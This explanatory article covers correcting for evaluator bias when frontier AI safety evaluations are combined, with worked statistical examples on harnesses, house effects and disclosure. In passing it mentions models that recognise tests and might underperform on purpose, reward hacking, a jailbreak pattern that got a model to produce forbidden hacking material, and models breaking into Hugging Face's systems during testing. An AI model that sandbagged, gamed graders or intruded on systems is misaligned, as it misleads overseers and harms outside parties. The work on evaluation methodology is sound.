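# Correcting for evaluator bias when combining AI safety evaluations

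## What evaluator bias is and why results for the same model differ

Evaluator bias is a consistent difference between the results one organisation gets when it tests AI models and the results that other organisations, or an ideal test, would get for the same models. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, because several organisations test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These organisations include the companies that build the models, independent research groups and government institutes, and their results for the same model can differ, sometimes widely. Anyone who has to act on the results can pick one, average them, or work out why they differ and correct for it. Opinion pollsters and medical statisticians have made such corrections for decades,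 and AI evaluators can borrow their methods.

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, a tendency for results to lean in the same direction from test to test. An evaluator can be biased without cheating, because it had less time, weaker tools, or a different purpose.

### From a task to a reported score

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes a capability evaluation as measuring how well a model performs on certain tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation uses harmful tasks or safe stand-ins for them. It works the same way as other capability evaluations, so a harmless example is enough to explain it.

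ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A language model cannot see a board or press a key, so the evaluator connects it to the game through software called a harness (or "scaffold"), which passes the state of the game to the model, carries back the model's move, and controls what the model can remember from earlier turns. The evaluator also sets a budget that limits how much text the model may produce, how many attempts it gets, and how much time or money it may use. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, decides what counts as success. For a puzzle game, a program is enough. The evaluator combines the results across games and publishes a percentage.

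The harness alone can change that percentage a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores for one model with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The alternative preserved the model's reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed usable. At the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 98.6% with the alternative, at about $17,000. If two organisations had each picked one of these harnesses, their results would have differed by 36 points without either making a mistake.

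A dangerous-capability evaluation uses a different task in place of the game. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Open-ended questions about biology are harder to grade. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes using a language model to grade answers with marking schemes written by domain experts, and calibrating it against human experts' scores.

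A safety evaluator usually wants to know how much a determined user could get out of a model, which may be far more than the model shows on a casual try. Elicitation is the effort to draw that performance out. UK AISI rewords prompts, adjusts settings, gives the model extra training in the domain, works around its safeguards and builds better harnesses. Even so, the institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. The remaining gap is the elicitation shortfall. Conversely, an evaluator who tunes a setup on the same tasks it later scores will overstate the model's ability, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

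### Who runs the tests

A company testing its own model has the deepest access and knows the system best. It can start testing during training, and it has computing infrastructure that outsiders mostly lack. To find out how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm, OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods. It did so because few organisations beyond the major labs could have repeated the work, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Companies also have their own private tasks, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says they may lack expertise in specialised or classified areas. Their incentives depend on the test. A high score on a coding test helps sell the model, while a high score on a weapons test can bring delay and expensive safeguards,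 so knowing that a result came from the developer is not enough to predict which way it is biased.

Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, bring their own methods, their own task collections and a reputation that depends on being believed, but they tend to be short of access and time. Until recently they mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, as GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes. Some testers said they now got days instead of weeks, and researchers often shared a single connection with a usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and submit publications for approval, and it never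 makes payment depend on the result. The payment rule removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but evaluators still have an interest in being invited back.

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and it secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as it set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Critics find the access narrow. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees.

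Government institutes can draw on national-security knowledge that nobody else has. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses private benchmarks that it built with universities and other federal agencies. For access to unreleased models, the institutes, too, depend largely on developers' cooperation. The framework that the White House settled in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Time also limits the institutes' work. UK AISI expects light automated tests to take a few days and a thorough examination with human experts to take several weeks. Institutes have no product to sell, but they do have mandates, and CAISI's includes assessing adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, the model did worse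 than it had on the developer's own evaluations. The developer may have been too generous or CAISI too severe, but a different choice of tests could also produce the gap, so the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Noise, house effects and shared bias

Part of any disagreement between results is sampling noise, or variation due to chance. A test contains a limited number of tasks, so a model that succeeds on half of all possible tasks of some kind may succeed on more or fewer than half of the fifty an evaluator picked. Models also vary from run to run on the same task. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss a 198-question science quiz under various prompts and settings and got scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, Epoch could not distinguish these differences from chance.

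A house effect is the consistent amount by which one evaluator's results lie above or below a stated reference, other things equal. For example, an evaluator whose harness lets the model lose access to its earlier work will tend to report low scores on long tasks, both over time and across similar models. Shared bias is an error common to all the evaluators. If all their harnesses have this weakness, they will all report scores that are too low, even though they may agree closely.

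The invented scores below show how the three behave. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a large pool of tasks under strong elicitation. Evaluators A, B and C each draw their own tasks at random from that pool and run each task once. Under their setups, the model's long-run success rates are 56%, 50% and 44%, respectively.

| Tasks per evaluator | A | B | C | Average of the three | Typical chance error in one score |
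|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 44% | 48% | 51% | 7 points |
| 500 | 55% | 52% | 43% | 50% | 2 points |
| 5,000 | 56% | 50% | 44% | 50% | under 1 point |

With 50 tasks, luck is large enough to put B below C, which is the wrong order. With 5,000 tasks, the effect of luck almost disappears, but the 12-point gap between A and C remains. More tasks won't close it because it comes from how A and C test. Relative to the average of the three, A's house effect is plus 6 points and C's is minus 6.

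The average is still 10 points below the true 60%, and this error is harder to detect. We know the true figure only because the example is invented. Real evaluators would see three scores scattered around 50% and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the answer was about 50%. Comparing A, B and C with one another reveals their house effects but not an error that all three make.

One plausible source of shared bias is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, 52% of samples showed clear signs that the model suspected an evaluation. The model still answered correctly, so this is not evidence that it was hiding ability. But a model that did hold back whenever it noticed a test could mislead every evaluator in the same direction.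 Common tools are another plausible source. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through its own coding agent, Codex. This is a sensible minimum and should bring evaluators' results closer together, but any weakness in Codex would affect all of those baselines.

Evaluators do not always disagree. When Epoch AI compared companies' self-reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own, it found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it tested. The harness matters less for multiple-choice questions than for long tasks with tools, so house effects are likely to be smaller. A bias of two or three points could also go undetected on a test with few questions.

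The puzzle games also provide an example of a large gap in scores without bad faith. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The Decoder reported that the model scored 38.3% with two ordinary settings switched on, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but had been well behind without them. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted the settings as fair. He was content for companies to use different settings as long as they report them and the cost.

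Evaluators sometimes bias their ratings deliberately and openly. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, asks whether an assessor should mark a company down for withholding information or give a best guess. If assessors give their best guess, companies benefit from hiding bad news. Marking companies down removes that benefit, but the ratings no longer reflect the assessor's honest estimate of the risk and will mislead outsiders who take them at face value.

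### What depends on the figure

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds in advance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model crosses one, the company has to add protections and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it continues training or releases the model. If the threshold in the invented example is 55%, A's result of 56% exceeds it, but B's and C's results and the average all fall below it. The true figure is 60%, so a company that trusted the average would release the model without the protections its own rules require. The people harmed would be those the model later helps someone attack.

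An estimate that is too high also does harm. The company delays or restricts a model that biologists and network defenders could have used, and it uses scarce expert time on a danger that doesn't exist. After a few false alarms, people may stop listening. For the gravest risks, most people would still prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. That preference is better handled by setting a cautious threshold than by inflating the estimate, because the next reader may add a safety margin without knowing that the number already contains one.

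How much companies act on outside results is less clear. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the count measures public documentation better than behaviour.

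### Two borrowed ideas

The term "house effect" comes from polling, where it means a firm's consistent lean relative to other firms. Polling firms differ in how they reach people, word questions and guess who will vote, so one firm may show a party three points higher than its competitors do, week after week. Someone who combines polls can estimate that lean from periods when several firms were polling the same race, and subtract it before averaging. This corrects only for differences between firms, so it fails when most firms miss in the same direction, as they did in the 2020 American presidential election, when polls generally overstated Joe Biden's lead. Pollsters learn of such a miss when the votes are counted, but AI evaluators have no comparable result to check against. The nearest equivalents are a later test that draws out more from the same model, or an incident like the one in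 July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

Meta-analysis comes from medicine and the social sciences. Suppose six trials of a blood-pressure drug report six different benefits. A meta-analyst gives more weight to the trials that measured the benefit more precisely, and checks whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the trials probably differ in something real, such as the dose or the age of the patients, and the combined estimate should carry a wider margin of uncertainty. This method is attractive for AI evaluations because it separates sampling noise from real differences between evaluators without anyone having to decide which evaluator is right. But a new AI model may have only two or three evaluations to combine, far fewer than the dozens of trials a medical review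 may have. Any flaw that all the studies share will also remain in the pooled result. Meta-analysis also assumes that the studies measured the same thing, which is often not true of AI evaluations. One evaluator may be looking for the best performance a model can give, and another for a fair comparison between models under identical conditions. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

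## Decide what the combined figure should measure

Anyone averaging several evaluators' results first has to decide what the average should estimate. For example, ARC Prize's headline figures for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative that preserves the model's reasoning between turns. ARC Prize published both on the day the model came out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Both figures are correct, but their average, 81%, is not the model's score with either harness.

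Cochrane, the organisation behind the standard handbook for medical reviews, warns that when trials really differ, a combined estimate can describe an effect that exists in no actual population. It doesn't forbid combining them, because mixing apples and oranges can be reasonable if the question is about fruit, even though the result is meaningless if the question is about apples. Reviewers therefore have to choose the question before they combine results.

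### Four possible targets

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators divides claims into three types: what a model can do under strong elicitation, how models compare, and how well safeguards hold up. It calls for different evidence for each.

For a claim about best performance, the evaluator should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. The report should describe this setup, say how many tokens and how much money and time it used, and explain why it is a credible proxy for the ability in question. The combined figure should specify a budget because success often depends on how much someone spends. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40, an attacker who can recognise success will spend about $800 on average to get one, so even a 5% success rate may be alarming. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested,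 OpenAI wants the report to call that score a lower bound.

To compare two models, the combined figure should measure the difference between them. The evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance.

Performance under one standard setup can also be worth measuring for its own sake, although OpenAI treats it mainly as a means of comparison. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by how long a human typically takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed with a given reliability. METR uses a common set of tasks and a few reusable harnesses, and when it changed the tasks and testing software, it retested models under the new setup. A series like this is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't measure how much more a determined attacker could get out of a model.

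For safeguard tests, the combined figure should measure the strongest attack that testers find within a stated total effort, because attackers need only one method that works and can then copy it. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that, applied turn after turn with a custom harness, got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. If three other teams had tried and failed, averaging the four outcomes into a 25% success rate would be misleading. The effort should be stated because ten teams will usually find a stronger attack than one. Capability tests should normally run without safeguards, since a refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the ability.

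OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and some of its advice goes against that interest, because stronger elicitation and calling a score a lower bound both tend to make its models look more dangerous. Other advice suits the company better. It offers its own Codex as an example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents, but Codex may not suit rivals' models as well as OpenAI's own. It also warns that too large a budget can make a safeguard failure look more likely or more severe than it is. That's true, but the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide how much a realistic attacker would spend.

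The basic division has support beyond OpenAI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which is made up of government institutes, makes a similar distinction in *Best Practice*. It advises evaluators to always score all models by the same criteria, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to what they want to learn.

### The target decides what counts as error

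Suppose a harness drops the model's notes partway through long tasks. If the combined figure should measure best performance, this is a defect, and OpenAI calls such avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure". If the figure should measure the difference between two models, the weakness is harmless as long as it lowers both models' scores equally. If a company sells the model with that harness, a buyer who wants to know how the product performs shouldn't correct for the weakness.

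Harnesses often don't hold models back equally. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They calculated a reliability for each ranking:

reliability = lasting differences ÷ (lasting differences + noise that can change the order)

Both parts are variances, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of particular model-and-harness pairs. It was between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, which ought to hold whichever harness someone uses. The data are the same in both cases, but a good fit between a model and a harness counts as signal when ranking pairs and as noise when ranking models.

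Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval around the 0.15, for example, runs from almost 0 to 0.58. The estimates are still enough to show that using the same harness for every model is a weak guarantee of a fair comparison.

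### These questions, or all questions like them

A test score can estimate two different things, even when everyone agrees on the harness. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

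The estimate can be the same number in both cases, but the error bars differ. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is the model's variation from run to run. For generalised accuracy, there is also the luck of which questions ended up in the test. With n questions and K runs of each, the standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: √(W / nK)
- generalised accuracy: √(B / n + W / nK)

W is the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over the questions, and B is the variance in the model's success rate across questions. Adding runs shrinks only the terms that contain K.

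On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half correctly and a 30% chance for each question in the other half. Its accuracy is 60%, W is 0.15 and B is 0.09.

| Runs of each question | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
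| 100 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |

However often the evaluator repeats the test, the error for the wider population stays at about 3 points. Only new questions will reduce it. This is how two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes of some pairs on a graduate-level science test. The summary also points out that the usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives valid error bars for generalised accuracy but bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. (AI 800-3 also uses mixed models, which can narrow the error bars at the price of more assumptions.)

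The distinction matters even more when combining results. Suppose two evaluators without house effects each run the same 100 questions ten times. Pooling their runs reduces the error for those questions from 1.2 points to 0.9, but it reduces the error for all such questions only from 3.2 to 3.1, because both evaluators used the same sample of questions. If each had drawn 100 different questions, the error for all such questions would have fallen to 2.3. Anyone who treats two runs of one public benchmark as independent evidence about a general ability will be overconfident.

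For dangerous capabilities, generalised accuracy is usually the better target, since attackers won't confine themselves to the benchmark's tasks. But "all such questions" includes only questions that someone might have written in the same way for the same test, not real attacks, and no error bar accounts for the difference between the two.

### Ranking models and placing one against a threshold

A constant house effect doesn't change how an evaluator ranks models, but it can change whether a model's score crosses a threshold. Suppose an evaluator's house effect is minus 8 points, and it reports 52% for one model and 47% for another. Correcting for the house effect raises the scores to 60% and 55%, so the first model still leads by 5 points. But if a safety framework sets its threshold at 55%, the first model's reported score is below the threshold and its corrected score is above it.

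Educational testers have long distinguished these two kinds of error. In an example from Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, students write essays on three topics and two people mark them all. The standard error is 0.30 for ranking the students and 0.35 for estimating how good each student is. The second is larger because it also matters whether the topics were hard for everyone and the markers strict with everyone.

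The gap can be much wider in AI testing. Hardy and colleagues found that score levels were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several. They concluded that their data couldn't support reliable absolute scores. This is a problem for safety frameworks, which depend on thresholds. But the benchmarks didn't test dangerous capabilities, and the calculation treated the harness as one random pick among many. An evaluator who names the harness in the target quantity removes that source of error, but the result then applies only to that harness.

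The mix of tasks can also change scores without changing the ranking. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) took results for 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and weighted the subjects equally, then by their number of questions, then with extra weight on science and mathematics. The scores changed but the ranking didn't. However, the leader was 10 or 11 points ahead under every weighting, and the ranking might have changed if the scores had been closer.

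The cancellation works only if the same evaluator tested both models. If different evaluators tested them, the difference between the scores includes the difference between the evaluators' house effects. A house effect also can't stay constant near the ends of the scale, because a harness can't take 20 points from a model that would otherwise score 10. If the harness instead halves every success rate, 80% and 40% become 40% and 20%. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them falls from 40 points to 20. A combined figure meant to measure how far ahead a model is therefore needs more protection from house effects than one meant to show only which model is ahead.

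### The same four reports for two questions

In this invented example, four evaluators test a new model and its predecessor for hacking ability. Each evaluator draws its own 500 tasks from a common pool and runs both models on them. Two evaluators tune their harnesses and allow $100 per task. The other two use a basic harness and allow $5.

| Evaluator | Setup | New model | Old model | Difference |
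|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tuned, $100 | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Independent group | Tuned, $100 | 64% | 53% | 11 points |
| First institute | Basic, $5 | 47% | 34% | 13 points |
| Second institute | Basic, $5 | 45% | 33% | 12 points |

All four reports can be combined to estimate whether the new model improved on the old one, and by how much. The basic setup lowers each model's score by about 20 points, so the differences between the two models agree across reports to well within chance. The average difference is 12 points, and pooling cuts the chance error from about 3 points in a single report to about 1.5. If the tuned setups had shown a gain of 20 points and the basic ones a gain of 4, the average would still have been 12, but it would have hidden the main finding, that the improvement appears only with good tools.

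Now suppose the developer's safety framework requires extra protections if the new model can solve more than 60% of such tasks with strong elicitation and $100 per task. Only the developer's and the independent group's results estimate performance under those conditions, and they average 66%. The institutes' scores of 47% and 45% are lower bounds on what the model can do with better tools and twenty times the money, so they are compatible with a true figure above 60%. Including them lowers the average to 56%, which is below the threshold. The institutes' results belong on a separate line of the report.

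Someone who chose the question after seeing the table could defend either 56% or 66%, and so could choose the side of the threshold.

### Writing the target down

FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) recommends that researchers define the target before they design a trial: the treatment, the patients, the outcome for each patient and the summary across patients. They also have to decide how to handle events that complicate the outcome, such as a patient switching to another drug. AI evaluators face similar complications when a model refuses a task or gets credit through reward hacking. Counting a refusal as a failure is right for estimating what users can get from the product with its safeguards on. To estimate the model's underlying ability, the evaluator needs results from a version that doesn't refuse.

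*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds the version of the benchmark, the date of the test and the rule for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. People who combine published reports will often have seen the headline scores already. They can still take the target from the decision they need to make, and publish it before they start calculating. A few sentences are enough:

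> We want to estimate [one model's success rate / the difference between two models / the strongest attack on a model's safeguards] on [these tasks / all tasks of this kind], using [model and benchmark versions, harness, tools, and safeguards on or off] and at most [budget]. [Grader] decides what counts as success, and we score refusals, broken tasks and reward hacking by [rule]. We will use the result to [rank the models / decide whether the figure exceeds a threshold]. We will pool reports that [condition] and show the others separately.

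For the threshold question in the example, it might read:

> We want to estimate the new model's success rate on all hacking tasks of this kind, using a harness tuned to the model, with safeguards off and at most $100 per task. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded. We count reward hacking as failure and leave out broken tasks. If the model refuses a task, we reword the prompt and rerun it. We will use the result to decide whether the rate exceeds 60%. We will pool reports that tuned the harness and allowed the full $100, and show the others separately as lower bounds.

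## Collect the reports and reconcile them before pooling

Once the target is written down, the next step is to gather every result that might bear on it and find out why the results differ. Many models will have few results to gather. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled 101,955 public results for 5,816 models, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. They applied the same threshold to short and long tests, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

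### The evidence table

An evidence table has one row for each result, so a report that gives scores with two harnesses gets two rows. The example entries below are for the first institute in the invented hacking test. That institute reported 47% for the new model.

| Column | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Exact version, who hosted it, refusals and filters on or off | Release candidate of 3 March, developer's servers, filters off |
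| Task set and version | Benchmark, edition, subset and measure | Hacking pool, version 2, random draw, share solved |
| Harness | Name, version and any tuning | Basic command-line agent, version 1.4, not tuned |
| Tools | What the model could use, including the internet | Terminal and debugger, no internet |
| Budget | Tokens, time or money per task, and reasoning effort | $5 per task, high effort |
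| Attempts | Tries per task and how they count | One |
| Grader | Person, program or model, and any checks on it | Program that looks for the hidden text |
| Refusals and disqualified runs | How many, and how they count | 6 refusals, reworded and rerun; 4 runs with reward hacking, counted as failures |
| Number of tasks | In the run and in the full test | 500 of 2,000 |
| Error bars | Size and kind | 2.2 points, one standard error, for all such tasks |
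| Level of access | What the evaluator could see and do, and for how long | Prompts and outputs only, nine working days, capped queries |
| Date | When the test ran | 10–20 March 2026 |

Benchmark names in reports can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The figure is actually the accuracy on one part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Model names can be ambiguous too, since "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" may or may not refer to the same model. The host also matters. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money.

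The tools column should always show whether the model had internet access. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's draft guidance treats this as a particularly consequential choice because a model that is online may look up the answers. A count of zero disqualified runs could mean either that the evaluator read the transcripts and found no cheating or that it never looked. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help when there are too many to read. The table should note whether anyone did this review.

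A table of released results omits any evaluation that a company refused or kept private.

### When a column is blank

Most tables will have gaps. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and none of the results on agent benchmarks included both the evaluation plan and its limits. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider reported, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers filled in none. The researchers gathered many results automatically from leaderboards and testing software, so some of the missing settings may be in documents that their tools didn't read.

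Detailed safety reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three were chosen partly because they were among the most detailed reports available. None gave the full elicitation procedure for any test.

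The obvious way to fill in a missing detail is to ask the evaluator. If the evaluator doesn't answer, the cell should read "not reported". If it's filled in on the assumption that the evaluator did what everyone else did, the table will show an agreement in method that nobody has checked.

Some blanks can be filled from other columns. If a report gives a score p on n tasks, each run once, but no error bars, the standard error of p as an estimate of the score on all such tasks is roughly √(p(1 − p) / n). For a score of 47% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 percentage points. The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated, so the true standard error will be larger if, say, ten of them involve breaking into the same system.

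A blank that can't be filled matters only if it could change the conclusion. In the hacking example, the developer's 68% and the independent group's 64% averaged 66%, against a threshold of 60%. Suppose a third evaluator tuned its harness and reported 52% but didn't state its budget, so nobody knows whether it allowed the $100 that the target requires. Including its result lowers the average to 61%, which is still above the threshold, so the missing budget doesn't affect the decision. If it had reported 45%, the average would fall to 59%, and the decision would depend on the missing budget. The combined report should then give the averages with and without the third result and the reason they differ.

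Reward hacking and leaked answers can each make a score too high, so an analyst can treat a poorly documented score as a lower bound on what the model can do only if someone checked for both.

Evaluators sometimes withhold a detail because it would help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Under it, the developer shows such details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. The table entry should then be "withheld", followed by the party's name. That is better evidence than "not reported", although readers still can't use the missing detail to explain a gap between scores.

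### Three institutes and one maths test

A pilot from October and November 2024 shows how much reconciliation can achieve. The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes all tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B and described the exercise in a report from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as NAAIMES was then called. They wanted to know what happens when several organisations run the same test, not to learn anything new about the model, so they used public benchmarks, some of them probably too easy for it. Their specialists met every week, worked with two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and recorded choices such as how random and how long the model's answers could be.

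One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but their results were 6.5 points apart.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| Average | 93.7% | 95.8% |
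| Standard deviation | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |

The US and UK reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points, about one standard error for a test with GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The three teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits and to output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A tight limit can cut the model off before it answers, and a parser that expects one format can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written in another. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

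The standard deviations come from each institute's distance from the average:

- before: √((2.7² + 1.1² + 3.8²) / 2) = 3.4 points
- after: √((0.6² + 1.0² + 0.4²) / 2) = 0.9 points

If evaluators can find the cause of a gap, they should fix it and use statistics only for the gaps they can't explain. Without the logs, a statistician would have had only the three original scores, which average 93.7%. The usual 95% interval for three results that far apart is about 8 points either way, which runs past 100%. After debugging, the average is 95.8% and the interval is about 2 points either way. Modelling the disagreement would have represented the uncertainty accurately, but the average would still have been 2 points too low because it included a faulty result. Estimating a house effect for Singapore wouldn't have helped much either. Singapore scored higher than the UK on SQuAD2.0, the pilot's reading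 test, so a bias estimated from one test would not have applied to the other.

The remaining 1.6-point difference between the US and the UK may have come from the worked examples, since the UK apparently used different ones, but three results aren't enough to tell.

Debugging can itself introduce bias, because people look hardest at the result that stands out and stop when the numbers agree. If a fault had raised Singapore's score from 90% to 96%, nobody would have had a reason to look for it. Evaluators should therefore check everyone's logs in the same way, including the logs behind scores that look right. They should correct a result only when they can point to the fault in a transcript or the code, and they should keep the original figure beside the corrected one in the table.

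The pilot was also an easy case. The model was open, the questions were public and harmless, and the three teams wanted to cooperate. Logs from a test of bioweapons knowledge are much harder to share.

### What evaluators are supposed to disclose

Anyone who asks an evaluator for missing details can now cite official guidance, NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is meant for technical staff at developers, at companies that deploy AI and at outside evaluators. Its reporting practices cover uncertainty, sharing the details of a test and qualifying the claims made from it. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each question as well as the total, and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial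 Public Draft* (2026) recommends also reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their own work. With these details, someone combining reports can separate the model's run-to-run variation from the variation caused by which questions happened to be in the test.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers much of the information needed for the evidence table. Evaluators should keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it, and record the model version, the host, the exact code version and all settings. They should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without those labels, an outsider could easily mistake a debugging run for a result and enter it in the table. In the network's earlier statement, *International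 consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that a report should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation used. They did not agree on how much to share when openness could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

Canada's advice is the most explicit about that problem. ISED, the government department behind the country's AI safety institute, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. It advises keeping dangerous test material, successful attack methods and a large share of the test questions out of public reports, but letting trusted bodies such as government institutes see more. As a result, perhaps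 only a government institute can compile a complete evidence table for a weapons test.

None of this guidance is binding, and the NIST and network documents are about automated tests. The network's document excludes attempts to break safeguards. It also refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, and most hacking evaluations test agents. STREAM fills part of the gap with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks.

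### How access limits what an evaluator can find

Two equally skilled evaluators can get different results because a company gave one of them more access to its model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What the evaluator can do |
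|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | Find some dangerous abilities and basic weaknesses in safeguards |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also train the model further and see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Draw out abilities that prompting misses, and estimate success rates more precisely |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | Search inside the model for hidden abilities, and test its safeguards separately |

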